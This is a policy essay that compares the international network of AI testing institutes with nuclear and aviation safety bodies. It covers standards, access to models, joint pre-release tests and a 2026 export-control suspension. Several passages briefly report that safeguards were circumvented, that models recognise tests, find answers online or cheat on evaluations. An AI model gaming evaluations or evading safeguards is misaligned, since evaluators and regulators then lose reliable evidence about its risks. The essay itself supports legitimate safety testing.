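# Can national AI safety institutes work as a network? Precedents from nuclear and aviation safety bodies

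## The AI institutes' network and the safety bodies it is compared with

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without the power to license a model or forbid its release. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the European Union began to meet as a network of such institutes (the Network). It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members share and compare testing methods. They have no authority over one another, and nearly all lack authority over the companies that build the models.

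The case for a network is that a handful of mostly American companies build the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and people in nearly every country use them. Civil aviation and nuclear power have faced a similar problem for decades. An airliner that one country has approved lands in many others, and fallout from a reactor accident drifts across borders. Regulators and plant operators in the two industries responded by building international bodies whose successes and failures are on record, and writers on AI policy often look to these bodies as precedents.

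### What an AI safety institute does

The AI safety institute model originated in Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the AI Safety Institute around the time of its Bletchley Park summit that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three together as technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

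The institutes mainly evaluate the safety of AI models. Testers give a model tasks in an area such as hacking or biology and score its performance to learn whether it could help someone do serious harm. The institutes also research better testing methods, write guidance for companies, and share technical knowledge between industry and government. They differ greatly in size. When Araujo and colleagues wrote, the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

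A regulator, by contrast, is a public body with legal power to approve, refuse or stop an activity. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ground a fleet, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down. An institute sees an unreleased model only because the developer has agreed to show it. In May 2026 the American institute signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Officials had also renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House finalised a testing framework in August 2026, but it is also voluntary, and officials had not published it by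 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggested in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that institutes could grow into something like the US road safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings that makers then advertise. But that agency also writes binding vehicle standards and can order recalls, whereas an institute that finds a serious fault has to persuade the developer to fix it or another part of government to step in. Araujo and colleagues note that some critics worry institutes work so closely with companies that they may lose their impartiality. That worry is hard to dismiss where an institute's access depends on goodwill.

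One member of the Network, the EU AI Office, is a regulator. It enforces the EU's AI Act and also has a unit that does much the same work as an institute. A worrying test result could therefore start a legal process in the EU but lead only to discussion in the UK or Japan.

### How the Network came about

Bilateral arrangements preceded the network. In April 2024 the American and British institutes signed a memorandum on close collaboration, the Americans opened a dialogue with the EU AI Office, and Britain made arrangements with Canada and France. At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. They declared a "shared ambition" to develop a network and named steps that it "may include", such as exchanging tests,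 sharing information about models, and monitoring accidents, but did not commit any signatory to taking them.

Germany and Italy signed at Seoul, but neither was on the list when the US government announced the first meeting that September. Kenya was. Ten members met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the American institute as first chair: the United States and Canada; Britain, France and the European Union; Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia; and Kenya, the only African member. In their mission statement, which Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reproduces, they describe the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They chose four areas of work:

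- research on AI safety;
- best practices for testing and evaluating models;
- common approaches to matters such as how to interpret test results;
- inclusion of countries at all stages of development, and the sharing of information.

The members also brought results from a first joint test and agreed on six qualities for risk assessments, including transparency and reproducibility. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated fakes and other synthetic content. The agenda still included how the members would govern themselves and how often they would meet, according to NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the meeting.

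Outsiders had suggestions. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed voting rights for countries with established institutes, lesser tiers for newcomers and observers, and a small secretariat in which the best-developed institutes, probably the British and the American, would hold permanent seats while others rotated. The change that came a year later was more modest. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name in favour of "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and made Britain "Network Coordinator", as UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records. When they met again in Seoul in July 2026, the ten members were the same and had just completed their first best practice document, according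 to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (AISI is the British institute, which has since swapped "Safety" for "Security" in its own name.)

The American institute has changed its name twice, and there are now doubts about its independence. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name is in keeping with a September order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), American officials said that they take part in the Network to promote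 practices that "reflect American values" and that they will "advocate for U.S. interests" there. These statements are less damaging than they may sound, because governments pursue their interests in every international body, including aviation's. The doubts about independence are more serious. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, said in October that the administration was planning to move three senior officials of the institute to the White House. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, 2026, *AP sources*). A foreign institute that receives an American finding now has reason to ask whether it reflects the institute's judgement or the White House's.

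### What the Network lacks

The Network has no treaty behind it, so a member that stays away or keeps a result to itself breaks no promise. It has no legal powers over its members or over developers. It also has no laboratory, so each test is run by a member's staff on that member's computers. Adan and colleagues thought in 2024 that the Network was better seen as a gathering of entities than as an entity itself, since it had no set procedure for admitting members or making decisions. The members' public statements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 mention a coordinator and plans for further meetings, but no voting rule, common budget or secretariat.

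China is also missing, although its developers work close to the frontier. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to resist admitting the Chinese government, and suggested that individual Chinese scientists or university centres might join as associates or observers. China's absence does not stop ten friendly governments from agreeing on how to score a test, but they cannot learn from each other about an accident at a Chinese company if none of them has heard of it.

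The Network's loose structure let members start without parliamentary consent and change its name and leadership in one meeting. Some governments now want something firmer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members in September 2026 to consider a new international body. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, would rather connect national institutes. Signatories of the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) recognised that the Network can help make test results comparable across countries. Nine governments signed, including four Network members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan), but the United States did not.

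### Three older safety bodies

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency in Montreal, established by a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its 193 member states agree on standards for matters such as airworthiness, pilots' licences and accident investigation. A standard is a written, agreed requirement or method, binding or not. ICAO's standards are close to binding, since a state must either follow them or notify ICAO that its own practice differs. National regulators, not ICAO, certify and ground aircraft. The most important is the regulator of the home state, meaning the country where a maker has its base and wins its first approval (aviation law calls it the state of design). ICAO can demand little from a government beyond disclosure. The pressure to comply comes from other governments, which need not recognise certificates that a state has issued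 under rules weaker than ICAO's minimum.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, dates from 1957 and has about 180 member states. In its safety role it publishes standards for nuclear plants, sends teams of foreign experts to countries that invite them, and passes on reports of accidents. The standards bind the agency's own operations and the projects it assists. Elsewhere they are binding only if a government makes them law. Treaties negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 add some binding duties. A party must give warning of an accident that could spread radiation abroad, and under the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 it must report on its own plants and answer questions from the other parties. The IAEA cannot inspect a plant's safety without an invitation, and it cannot close a plant.

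The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) consists of the companies and state enterprises that run nuclear power plants. They founded it in Moscow in 1989, three years after Chernobyl, and all the world's commercial operators now belong. Engineers from other operators visit a member's plant, watch how people work there, and give the management a confidential report. WANO has no legal authority, but members must accept these visits to belong. The pressure to act on a bad report comes from fellow operators and the company's own leadership.

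WANO is the closest legal match for the Network, but its members own the plants. An operator that learns of a weakness can start repairing it right away, whereas an institute that learns of a weakness in a model has to go to the company that owns it. The true equivalent of WANO for AI would be an association of developers. ICAO and the IAEA resemble the Network in that their members are governments, but those governments have domestic regulators that can issue orders based on what they learn. Chinese regulators or operators also take part in all three bodies.

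### Nuclear safety, safeguards and "an IAEA for AI"

The IAEA's second role is safeguards, the inspections that check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. This role is better known than the agency's work on nuclear safety, which aims to prevent accidents at nuclear plants, and it comes with much stronger powers. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, member states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards. Inspectors count the material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples, and the agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its obligations.

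People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually mean an inspectorate, like the safeguards side of the IAEA. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed such a body in 2023, an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy their models. The Network has far more in common with the IAEA's safety work, in which experts from different countries compare methods and advise one another.

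*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, interstate rivalry, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Works on the early years often discuss the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. One of the reviewed studies concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and warns that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. CSIS listed the chance to extend American leadership among the reasons for having the Network. The parallel is weak for now because the Network does not require members to give anything up. It would become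 stronger if membership began to determine who may sell models in which countries.

The idea of an IAEA for AI appears often in these works, as do objections to it. Critics point out that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that AI changes faster than institutions do, that private companies lead the field, and that governments do not agree on the risks as they did after Hiroshima. The first two objections apply mainly to safeguards, since institutes that compare test methods do not need to search for hidden stockpiles. The objections about speed and private companies also apply fully to safety cooperation. A reactor design stays in service for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months.

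The last objection is weaker than it looks, because operators and governments built reactors before they shared a view of the danger. Much of their cooperation on safety, including WANO and the Convention on Nuclear Safety, came only after Chernobyl had led them to share one. This history offers little reassurance to anyone hoping for cooperation on AI safety before an accident.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes bold proposals respectable enough to discuss. On this view, even a lesson that fails to transfer is a finding, which seems right if someone identifies exactly which difference made it fail. But the review treats nuclear safety mostly as a matter of domestic regulation and draws its international lessons mostly from weapons control, so it has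 little on how safety bodies work together across borders. An exception is a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety and security with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the more complex the technology, the more trust the two sides needed, because explaining how it works exposes sensitive information.

AI institutes face this difficulty in their daily work. Adan and colleagues observe that an institute can share its strategy, its testing software or its definition of an accident at little risk. Evaluation results are riskier to share. If they show how well a model can attack computer networks, a government may treat them as a national security secret. A company may also be less willing to hand over a model if it knows that the results will be shared with nine other governments.

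### A test of whether a network works

One test of whether a network works at a task is whether its members get safety information they could not get alone, rely on it, and act on it. This is stricter than counting meetings and joint statements, which are poor evidence of safety. For example, an arrangement would pass if a European regulator received American flight-test data on a new airliner, used the data in place of its own flights, and then ordered a change to the cockpit before letting the aircraft into service. It would fail if the data never arrived, if the regulator repeated all the flight tests because it distrusted the data, or if it read the data but took no action.

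An institute without legal powers cannot issue orders, so acting has to include weaker steps, such as changing its own evaluations, warning its government or pressing a developer to delay a release. Counting these steps makes the test easier to pass formally but harder to verify, because much of this activity leaves no public record.

The test applies to seven tasks: agreeing on standards, getting access to models built abroad, testing together, relying on each other's work, reviewing each other, reporting accidents, and making members comply. Several of these tasks have technical names that sound alike, but they commit the parties to different things.

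| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Joint test | Several institutes run or score the same tests on the same models, to compare methods and results |
| Joint review | Several regulators examine one design together, and each keeps its own decision |
| Recognition | A country accepts another's test data, finding or approval in place of its own |
| Validation | An aviation authority makes a shorter check of an aircraft type that another authority has already certified, and then approves it |
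| Peer review | Experts from counterparts abroad examine a regulator, institute or operator |
| Audit | An international body or foreign authority examines a country or organisation against fixed questions and records a score or finding |

An audit can embarrass a government, which a peer review rarely does, because an audit produces a result that others can compare and use. Validation is less than full recognition because the second authority relies on most of the first authority's work but still issues its own approval.

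## Agreeing on common standards

Two institutes can compare their test results only if they measured roughly the same thing in roughly the same way, so the Network's members began with test methods. ICAO and the IAEA have written standards for decades. Both have experts draft them and consult every member state, but only ICAO requires governments to declare where they depart from its standards.

### ICAO: adoption by default, with declared exceptions

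Article 37 of the Chicago Convention commits governments to making their aviation rules as uniform as practicable and gives ICAO the job of writing the standards. ICAO now maintains over 12,000 standards and recommended practices across 19 annexes to the treaty and six sets of procedures. A recommended practice is less binding than a standard because the treaty does not require states to report when they depart from a recommended practice.

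A new standard starts as a proposal from accident investigators, a government, a regional body or industry, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*. A panel of specialists from governments and industry drafts the text. The nineteen members of the ICAO Air Navigation Commission review it, send it to states and industry for comment, and revise it before it goes to ICAO's 36-state Council. Under Article 90 of the Convention, the Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and it takes effect unless a majority of all member states, at least 97 of 193, object. States normally have about four months to object. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a majority had never done so in more than seventy years.

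ICAO says it usually takes about two years to go from proposal to adoption, but even small changes can take longer. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 54 to Annex 11* (2025), a letter to member governments, concerns little more than the definitions of a weather authority and a weather service provider in the rules for air traffic control. ICAO expected the change to cost industry nothing. The Air Navigation Commission first reviewed it in November 2022 and asked governments for comments in January 2023. By the final review in June 2024, 74 states and five international organisations had replied. The Council adopted the amendment in April 2025, 28 months after the first review, and it applied from November 2025.

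The duty to follow a standard or declare a difference comes from Article 38, and ICAO passes each declaration on to all the other states. The 2025 letter describes standards as having "conditional binding force", meaning that they bind a state except where it has filed a difference. Differences fall into three categories:

- Category A: the national rule is stricter than the standard.
- Category B: the national rule differs in kind, or reaches the same goal by other means.
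- Category C: the national rule is weaker, or the state has put the standard into practice only partly or not at all.

States have to declare stricter rules too, because foreign airlines may have to meet them. Regulators can use the resulting list to look up where another country falls short.

The list of states' differences from ICAO standards is incomplete. ICAO's governing bodies have repeatedly complained that states file their differences late and don't keep them up to date. A state that has filed nothing may comply fully, or its officials may never have checked. ICAO's audits catch some of these cases. States also miss deadlines for applying standards, and a working paper for ICAO's 2022 Assembly suggested that drafters may misjudge how hard a new rule is to carry out.

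### The IAEA and WENRA: voluntary standards that regulators adopt

The IAEA arranges its safety standards in three tiers. The top tier, the Safety Fundamentals, sets out one objective and ten principles. Below it, the Safety Requirements state what a plant, its operator and its regulator must achieve. The Safety Guides recommend ways of doing so, but an operator may use another method if it meets the requirement equally well. According to IAEA's *International Safety Standards*, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, approves the requirements, and its Director General can approve guides. The requirements bind only the agency's own work and the projects it assists. For other activities, IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* leaves states to adopt the principles "at their own discretion".

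Many national regulators adopt the IAEA's safety standards in some form. The British nuclear regulator used them as a benchmark when it reviewed its own assessment principles, according to ONR's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*. Regulators elsewhere write parts of the standards into national rules.

An IAEA standard goes through fourteen steps. Staff first write a proposal, which an internal committee, specialist committees from member states and a senior commission must all approve before drafting starts. Outside experts help with the draft, the committees review it, and governments have 120 days to comment. Staff then record how they dealt with each comment, and the committees review those responses. The minimum times in the IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) add up to 23 months for the first eleven steps, and final editing and endorsement come after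 that.

Major revisions take far longer. The current requirements for nuclear plant design date from 2016, when the agency revised them after the Fukushima accident, and they mainly address water-cooled reactors. Several countries now plan reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt. IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) schedules a revision from July 2025, when the internal committee was due to approve the plan, to publication in mid-2031. Governments will not receive the draft for comment until early 2029. Staff expect the work to take about 400 weeks of outside experts' time.

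One reason to accept some of this slowness is that governments build the upper tiers into national regulations, so frequent changes would force them to keep rewriting their own rules. In its long-term plan for the standards, the IAEA (2025) therefore aims to keep them stable, although it also wants a faster process. The plan rules out a guide on a new topic until experts understand it well enough, but staff can publish a less formal report in the meantime.

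European nuclear regulators found a way to give voluntary standards practical effect. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) brings together the heads of national regulators but has no power over its members. In 2006 it published a few hundred "reference levels" for existing reactors, which drew on the IAEA's standards. Each regulator compared its country's rules and plant practices with these levels, and regulators from other countries checked the comparison. Where national law fell short, the regulator worked to change it.

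WENRA had the same legal standing as the Network has today, but its members could write the agreed levels into binding rules or press their governments to do so. Among the Network's members, only the EU AI Office has comparable powers. The other institutes could still copy WENRA's checking process, with each comparing its test procedures with an agreed text, publishing the gaps, and letting a foreign institute review the result.

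### What the Network has agreed

The Network published its first substantive points of agreement in February 2026, after a workshop in San Diego two months earlier. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its typical performance. They should check their results for errors, for instance by reading transcripts. Their reports should allow others to repeat the work, treat each test separately, state how uncertain the results are, and put the main findings in plain language. Tests should cover different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

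Few researchers would object to any of this, and American officials called it a "preliminary consensus". The five questions that members left open are more revealing:

- whether a test should rest on a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm;
- what evaluators should do first when money and staff are short;
- which information they should share and which they should withhold;
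- how flexible a template for reports should be;
- how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model.

Of these, the question about sharing matters most to a network, since one institute cannot repeat another's test without knowing how it was done. By July, the Canadian institute had published an answer, according to AISI. The institute favours openness about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold test questions on chemical, biological or cyber attacks and details of how to get around safeguards. The French institute proposed that evaluators with few resources first work out which decision the results will inform, then start with light tests. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Each paper gives one institute's view, so the Network has not settled the questions.

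The more detailed text is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* document of July 2026. It is meant for third-party evaluators (testers other than the developer) and does not commit the institutes to following it. It covers automated evaluation, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers, and it assumes that the tests already exist. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, although the members had made common approaches to interpretation one of their four areas of work in 2024.

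Within this narrow field, the guidance on objectives is that evaluators should write down why they are testing, define the ability in question and explain why the chosen tasks measure it. They should also avoid tests so easy that all the leading models score near the top.

To keep results comparable, the members advise evaluators to mark all models with the same criteria and the same grader. Evaluators may vary the wording of a question or the model's reasoning effort when they want to find out what each model can do at its best, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. This flexibility is sensible, but it means two institutes can both follow the guidance and report different scores for the same model.

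Elicitation means getting a model to perform at the level a test is meant to measure, often its full ability. Testers repeatedly adjust prompts and settings based on the results. If they do this with the same questions they use for the final score, they may only find settings that suit those questions. The Network members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Their remedy is to split the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, a tester might use 5 for first experiments, 145 for tuning and 50 for the final score.

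A final set of 50 questions is small. If a model answers half of them correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. Two institutes that drew different sets of 50 could therefore get scores almost 20 points apart by chance alone. The members acknowledge in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

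Evaluators should keep a full log of each run, including what went into the model, what came out and how the grader marked it. They should also record the model version, the company that served it, the version of the test code and all the settings. A second institute can then investigate a surprising score without starting again. It may find that the model found the answers online, recognised that it was being tested, or ran in a degraded form on the provider's computers. The guidance covers all three problems, but the members concede that they have no settled way to measure a model's awareness of a test when the model does not mention it.

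### How the document relates to NIST AI 800-2

Much of the detail is in NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models that the American institute wrote and released for public comment in early 2026. The Network presents its own document as a complement to that draft, with more specific advice for third-party evaluators, especially on elicitation. It refers readers to the draft for a fuller treatment of objectives, choice of tests, settings and code. Its principles for designing a test (comparability, realism and control of costs) also follow the draft. In February, NIST noted that the consensus reflected many of the American institute's ongoing efforts.

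Borrowing the American institute's draft saved the Network time, and it makes sense for a member with a good draft to offer it. However, the institute can revise or withdraw the draft without asking the other nine members, who would then be referring evaluators to a changed or withdrawn text. Given the doubts about the institute's independence, the members would do better to copy the parts they rely on into a document they control together.

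### Binding detail or voluntary method

If a binding, detailed standard required every institute to use the same questions, settings and grader, differences between scores would reflect the models rather than the testers. A government could rely on a foreign result without first checking the testers' methods, and developers would find it harder to seek out a lenient evaluator. In aviation, the duty to recognise foreign certificates rests on a firm minimum standard of this kind.

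Voluntary methods suit a young science better than binding rules, because some of today's practices will surely prove mistaken and a binding rule would spread those mistakes to ten countries. The IAEA's reluctance to write guides on immature subjects supports this caution. Most institutes also lack the legal power to bind anyone, and a text that needed new laws in ten jurisdictions might never appear.

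*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) frames the choice between a small group of like-minded governments and a worldwide process as a trade-off among speed, legitimacy and expertise. It rates the small group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and gives the worldwide process the opposite ratings. It considers the small group well suited to standards for testing and measurement, which is the work the Network has taken on. The main worldwide bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), work slowly and typically revise a standard every five years.

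The same paper points out that voluntary standards can become binding when lawmakers refer to them. This may happen to the Network's methods first in the EU. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, already requires tests to be valid and reproducible. If officials used the Network's guidance to decide what counts as valid, a text by ten governments would shape what companies must do in the EU. Countries outside the Network could then fairly object that they had no say. The signatories of the Paris Declaration, who promised a common framework, will also have to decide whether to use the Network's guidance.

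ICAO's system of declared differences is something in between, and it looks like the most useful precedent here. The Network could keep its methods voluntary and ask each institute to publish a short list of where its practice is stricter, different or weaker. This would need no treaty and no power over developers. A British tester reading a Japanese result could see, for example, that the Japanese institute had left the model's safeguards on. ICAO has trouble with late filings even though a treaty requires states to file, which suggests that the lists would go out of date unless the Network's coordinator chased institutes for updates. It would be simpler to attach a declaration to each published result.

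### Can standards keep up?

AI changes much faster than reactors or aircraft do. One common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The Network's first best practice document appeared 20 months after its first meeting. At METR's rate, the time horizon would double between five and six times in 20 months, becoming about 47 times as long.

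The rate may not have held for the whole period, but METR's own figures are similar. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That is nearly five doublings, also in 20 months.

| Standard | Period | Months | Doublings at one per 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ICAO standard | Proposal to adoption | About 24 | 6.7 |
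| ICAO's weather definitions | First review to adoption | 28 | 7.8 |
| IAEA reactor design requirements | Approval of plan to publication (scheduled) | About 70 | About 19 |
| Network's best practice document | First meeting to completion | 20 | 5.6 |
| Network's best practice document | San Diego workshop to completion | 7 | 1.9 |

The Network looks faster in the final row. Its members spent much of 2025 on other work, and they finished the document only seven months after meeting in San Diego. Even in that time, a model's time horizon would have nearly quadrupled. Nobody knows whether the trend can last until 2031, so the figure for the IAEA is not a forecast, but it does show that the Network cannot copy the agency's timetable.

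Defenders of slow, careful standards can reply that a standard for methods stays useful longer than a limit on capability. If governments had agreed in March 2025 to examine any model with a time horizon above two hours, within months the rule would have covered every leading model rather than only the unusual ones. The instruction to keep tuning questions separate from final questions is equally sound for a model that can work for one hour and a model that can work for 27. The planned revision of the reactor requirements follows the same pattern. IAEA staff expect the first 42 requirements, which cover management and general design, to stay mostly neutral between technologies, while most of the new text will concern particular reactor systems.

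The reply is largely right about principles, but weaker for practical advice on testing. Advice on which tests to use goes out of date when the leading models reach full marks, and advice on spotting a model that cheats or recognises a test may fail as models improve. The Network could handle this much as the IAEA does, by putting stable principles in one document and advice that dates quickly in another. It could then review the second every few months without reopening the first.

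A change in what AI models do can also make a sound method less relevant. METR's long tasks are work for agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps without help. The July document leaves tests of agents largely to other publications, but network members have said they will turn to agents next. Tests of agents depend on the software that connects a model to its tools and on the sealed computer environment it works in, so the members will have more settings to agree on than they had for question-and-answer tests.

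## Getting access to models built in another country

An agreed test method is useful only to an institute that can run it on the right model. For most of the Network's members, the models that matter belong to American companies, and the best time to test them is before release, when the developer can still fix a fault. Nuclear and aviation regulators also need information from foreign companies, and they usually get it because those companies cannot build or sell without the regulators' approval.

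### Why foreign regulators see confidential files

In 2017 a joint venture of China General Nuclear, a Chinese state company, and the French utility EDF asked British regulators to assess a Chinese reactor design, the HPR1000, for a site at Bradwell in Essex. Over the next five years the venture gave the regulators a detailed safety case, answered questions and changed parts of the design. The regulators accepted the design in February 2022. The assessment was optional, but nobody may build a nuclear plant in Britain without a licence from the nuclear regulator, and a vendor that withholds its files is unlikely to get its design licensed. Relations between Britain and China worsened during those years, but the venture still had a commercial reason to keep answering questions.

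Aircraft makers are in the same position. Before a European airline can fly a new American airliner, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to approve the type, and its engineers can ask for test data and design documents. The maker hands over trade secrets because the regulator must keep them confidential and because the alternative is to lose the European market. (Some nuclear regulators also share parts of a vendor's files with each other.)

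The home state can also obstruct access. US law, for instance, restricts exports of reactor technology, so an American vendor may need its government's permission to send files abroad. But a government that blocks the files is likely to lose the export too, which gives it a reason to approve them.

Most AI institutes have no such leverage. A developer can sell a model to British or Japanese businesses without asking that country's institute, so it loses no customers by denying the institute access, and its government loses no exports. A ban on untested models would change that, but most members would need new laws to impose one.

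Access to a model can also mean much less than access to a reactor's safety case. The evaluator METR (2026) had ten business days with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September. METR's staff could send the model requests through a software interface (API) and read its reasoning, but they based their assessment mainly on information from Anthropic: the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. A tester with ten days and none of that information would have to guess at much of it.

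### Agreement, referral or legal power

An institute can reach a foreign model by agreement with the developer, through the developer's home state, or by legal power.

The British institute relies on agreements with developers for access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Agreements need no legislation, and a developer may be more open with testers who cannot fine it. But the developer also sets the terms. Even METR, which is independent of Anthropic, had to let the company review and edit its summary before signing off on the final text.

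Under home-state referral, the home state's institute tests a model first and then brings in foreign colleagues or asks the developer to admit them. This could help small institutes, such as Kenya's, that a developer has little reason to deal with directly. One set of security checks could also serve several countries. But foreign testers start late and see only what the home state passes on. The American institute might also be unable to secure access for others, because its own access also depends on developers' consent.

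Only the EU AI Office has strong legal powers to obtain access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the Office, can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents do not settle whether it complies with the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate an EU-wide risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

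The Office had carried out no technical evaluations by March 2025, according to *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Its enforcement powers over these models took effect only on 2 August 2026, and it is unclear whether the Office has used those powers to demand access to a model.

These powers have two limits that matter for a network. First, they apply only to models on the EU market, so a developer can avoid them by launching elsewhere first, and even a cooperative developer may have no obligations to the Office until launch day. Second, the developer's home state may forbid what the EU demands. If the US government barred all foreigners from a model and the EU demanded access to it, the developer would have to break one of the two laws or withdraw the model from Europe, and it would most likely withdraw.

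When one institute gains access to a model, by whatever route, its partners do not automatically gain access too. Thurnherr and colleagues recommended that the British institute and the EU AI Office work together on evaluations of released models, but work separately on any that require very sensitive information or deep access to a model. A developer that voluntarily gave the British institute access might object if the findings reached EU officials who can fine it.

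### The joint tests of 2024

Access across borders worked best in late 2024. That August, the American institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that promised it access to major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December.

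The two institutes tested Sonnet and o1 in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested the strength of Sonnet's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new models with earlier ones. The American institute found that publicly known tricks got around Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases. On 40 public hacking exercises, o1 solved 45%, while the best earlier model solved 35%.

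The institutes gave Anthropic their findings on Sonnet before release. They published reports on both models, four weeks after Sonnet came out and about two weeks after o1 did. They described the testing time as limited and the findings as preliminary. The public learned the findings only once the models were in use, but could at least see which tests each institute had run and how the models had scored.

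Only two of the ten members took part, the two with the closest ties to the developers. The tests were still a success, because two governments examined the same unreleased models, each could check its results against the other's, and at least one developer heard about weaknesses in time to act on them. The British institute had evaluated 16 models by March 2025, according to Thurnherr and colleagues.

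### The reversal of 2026

The arrangement still seemed to work in early June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic launched a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the British institute had helped the US government and private testers try to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

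That statement came three days after the launch. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. To comply, it had to switch both models off for all customers. The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent legal process.

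The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.
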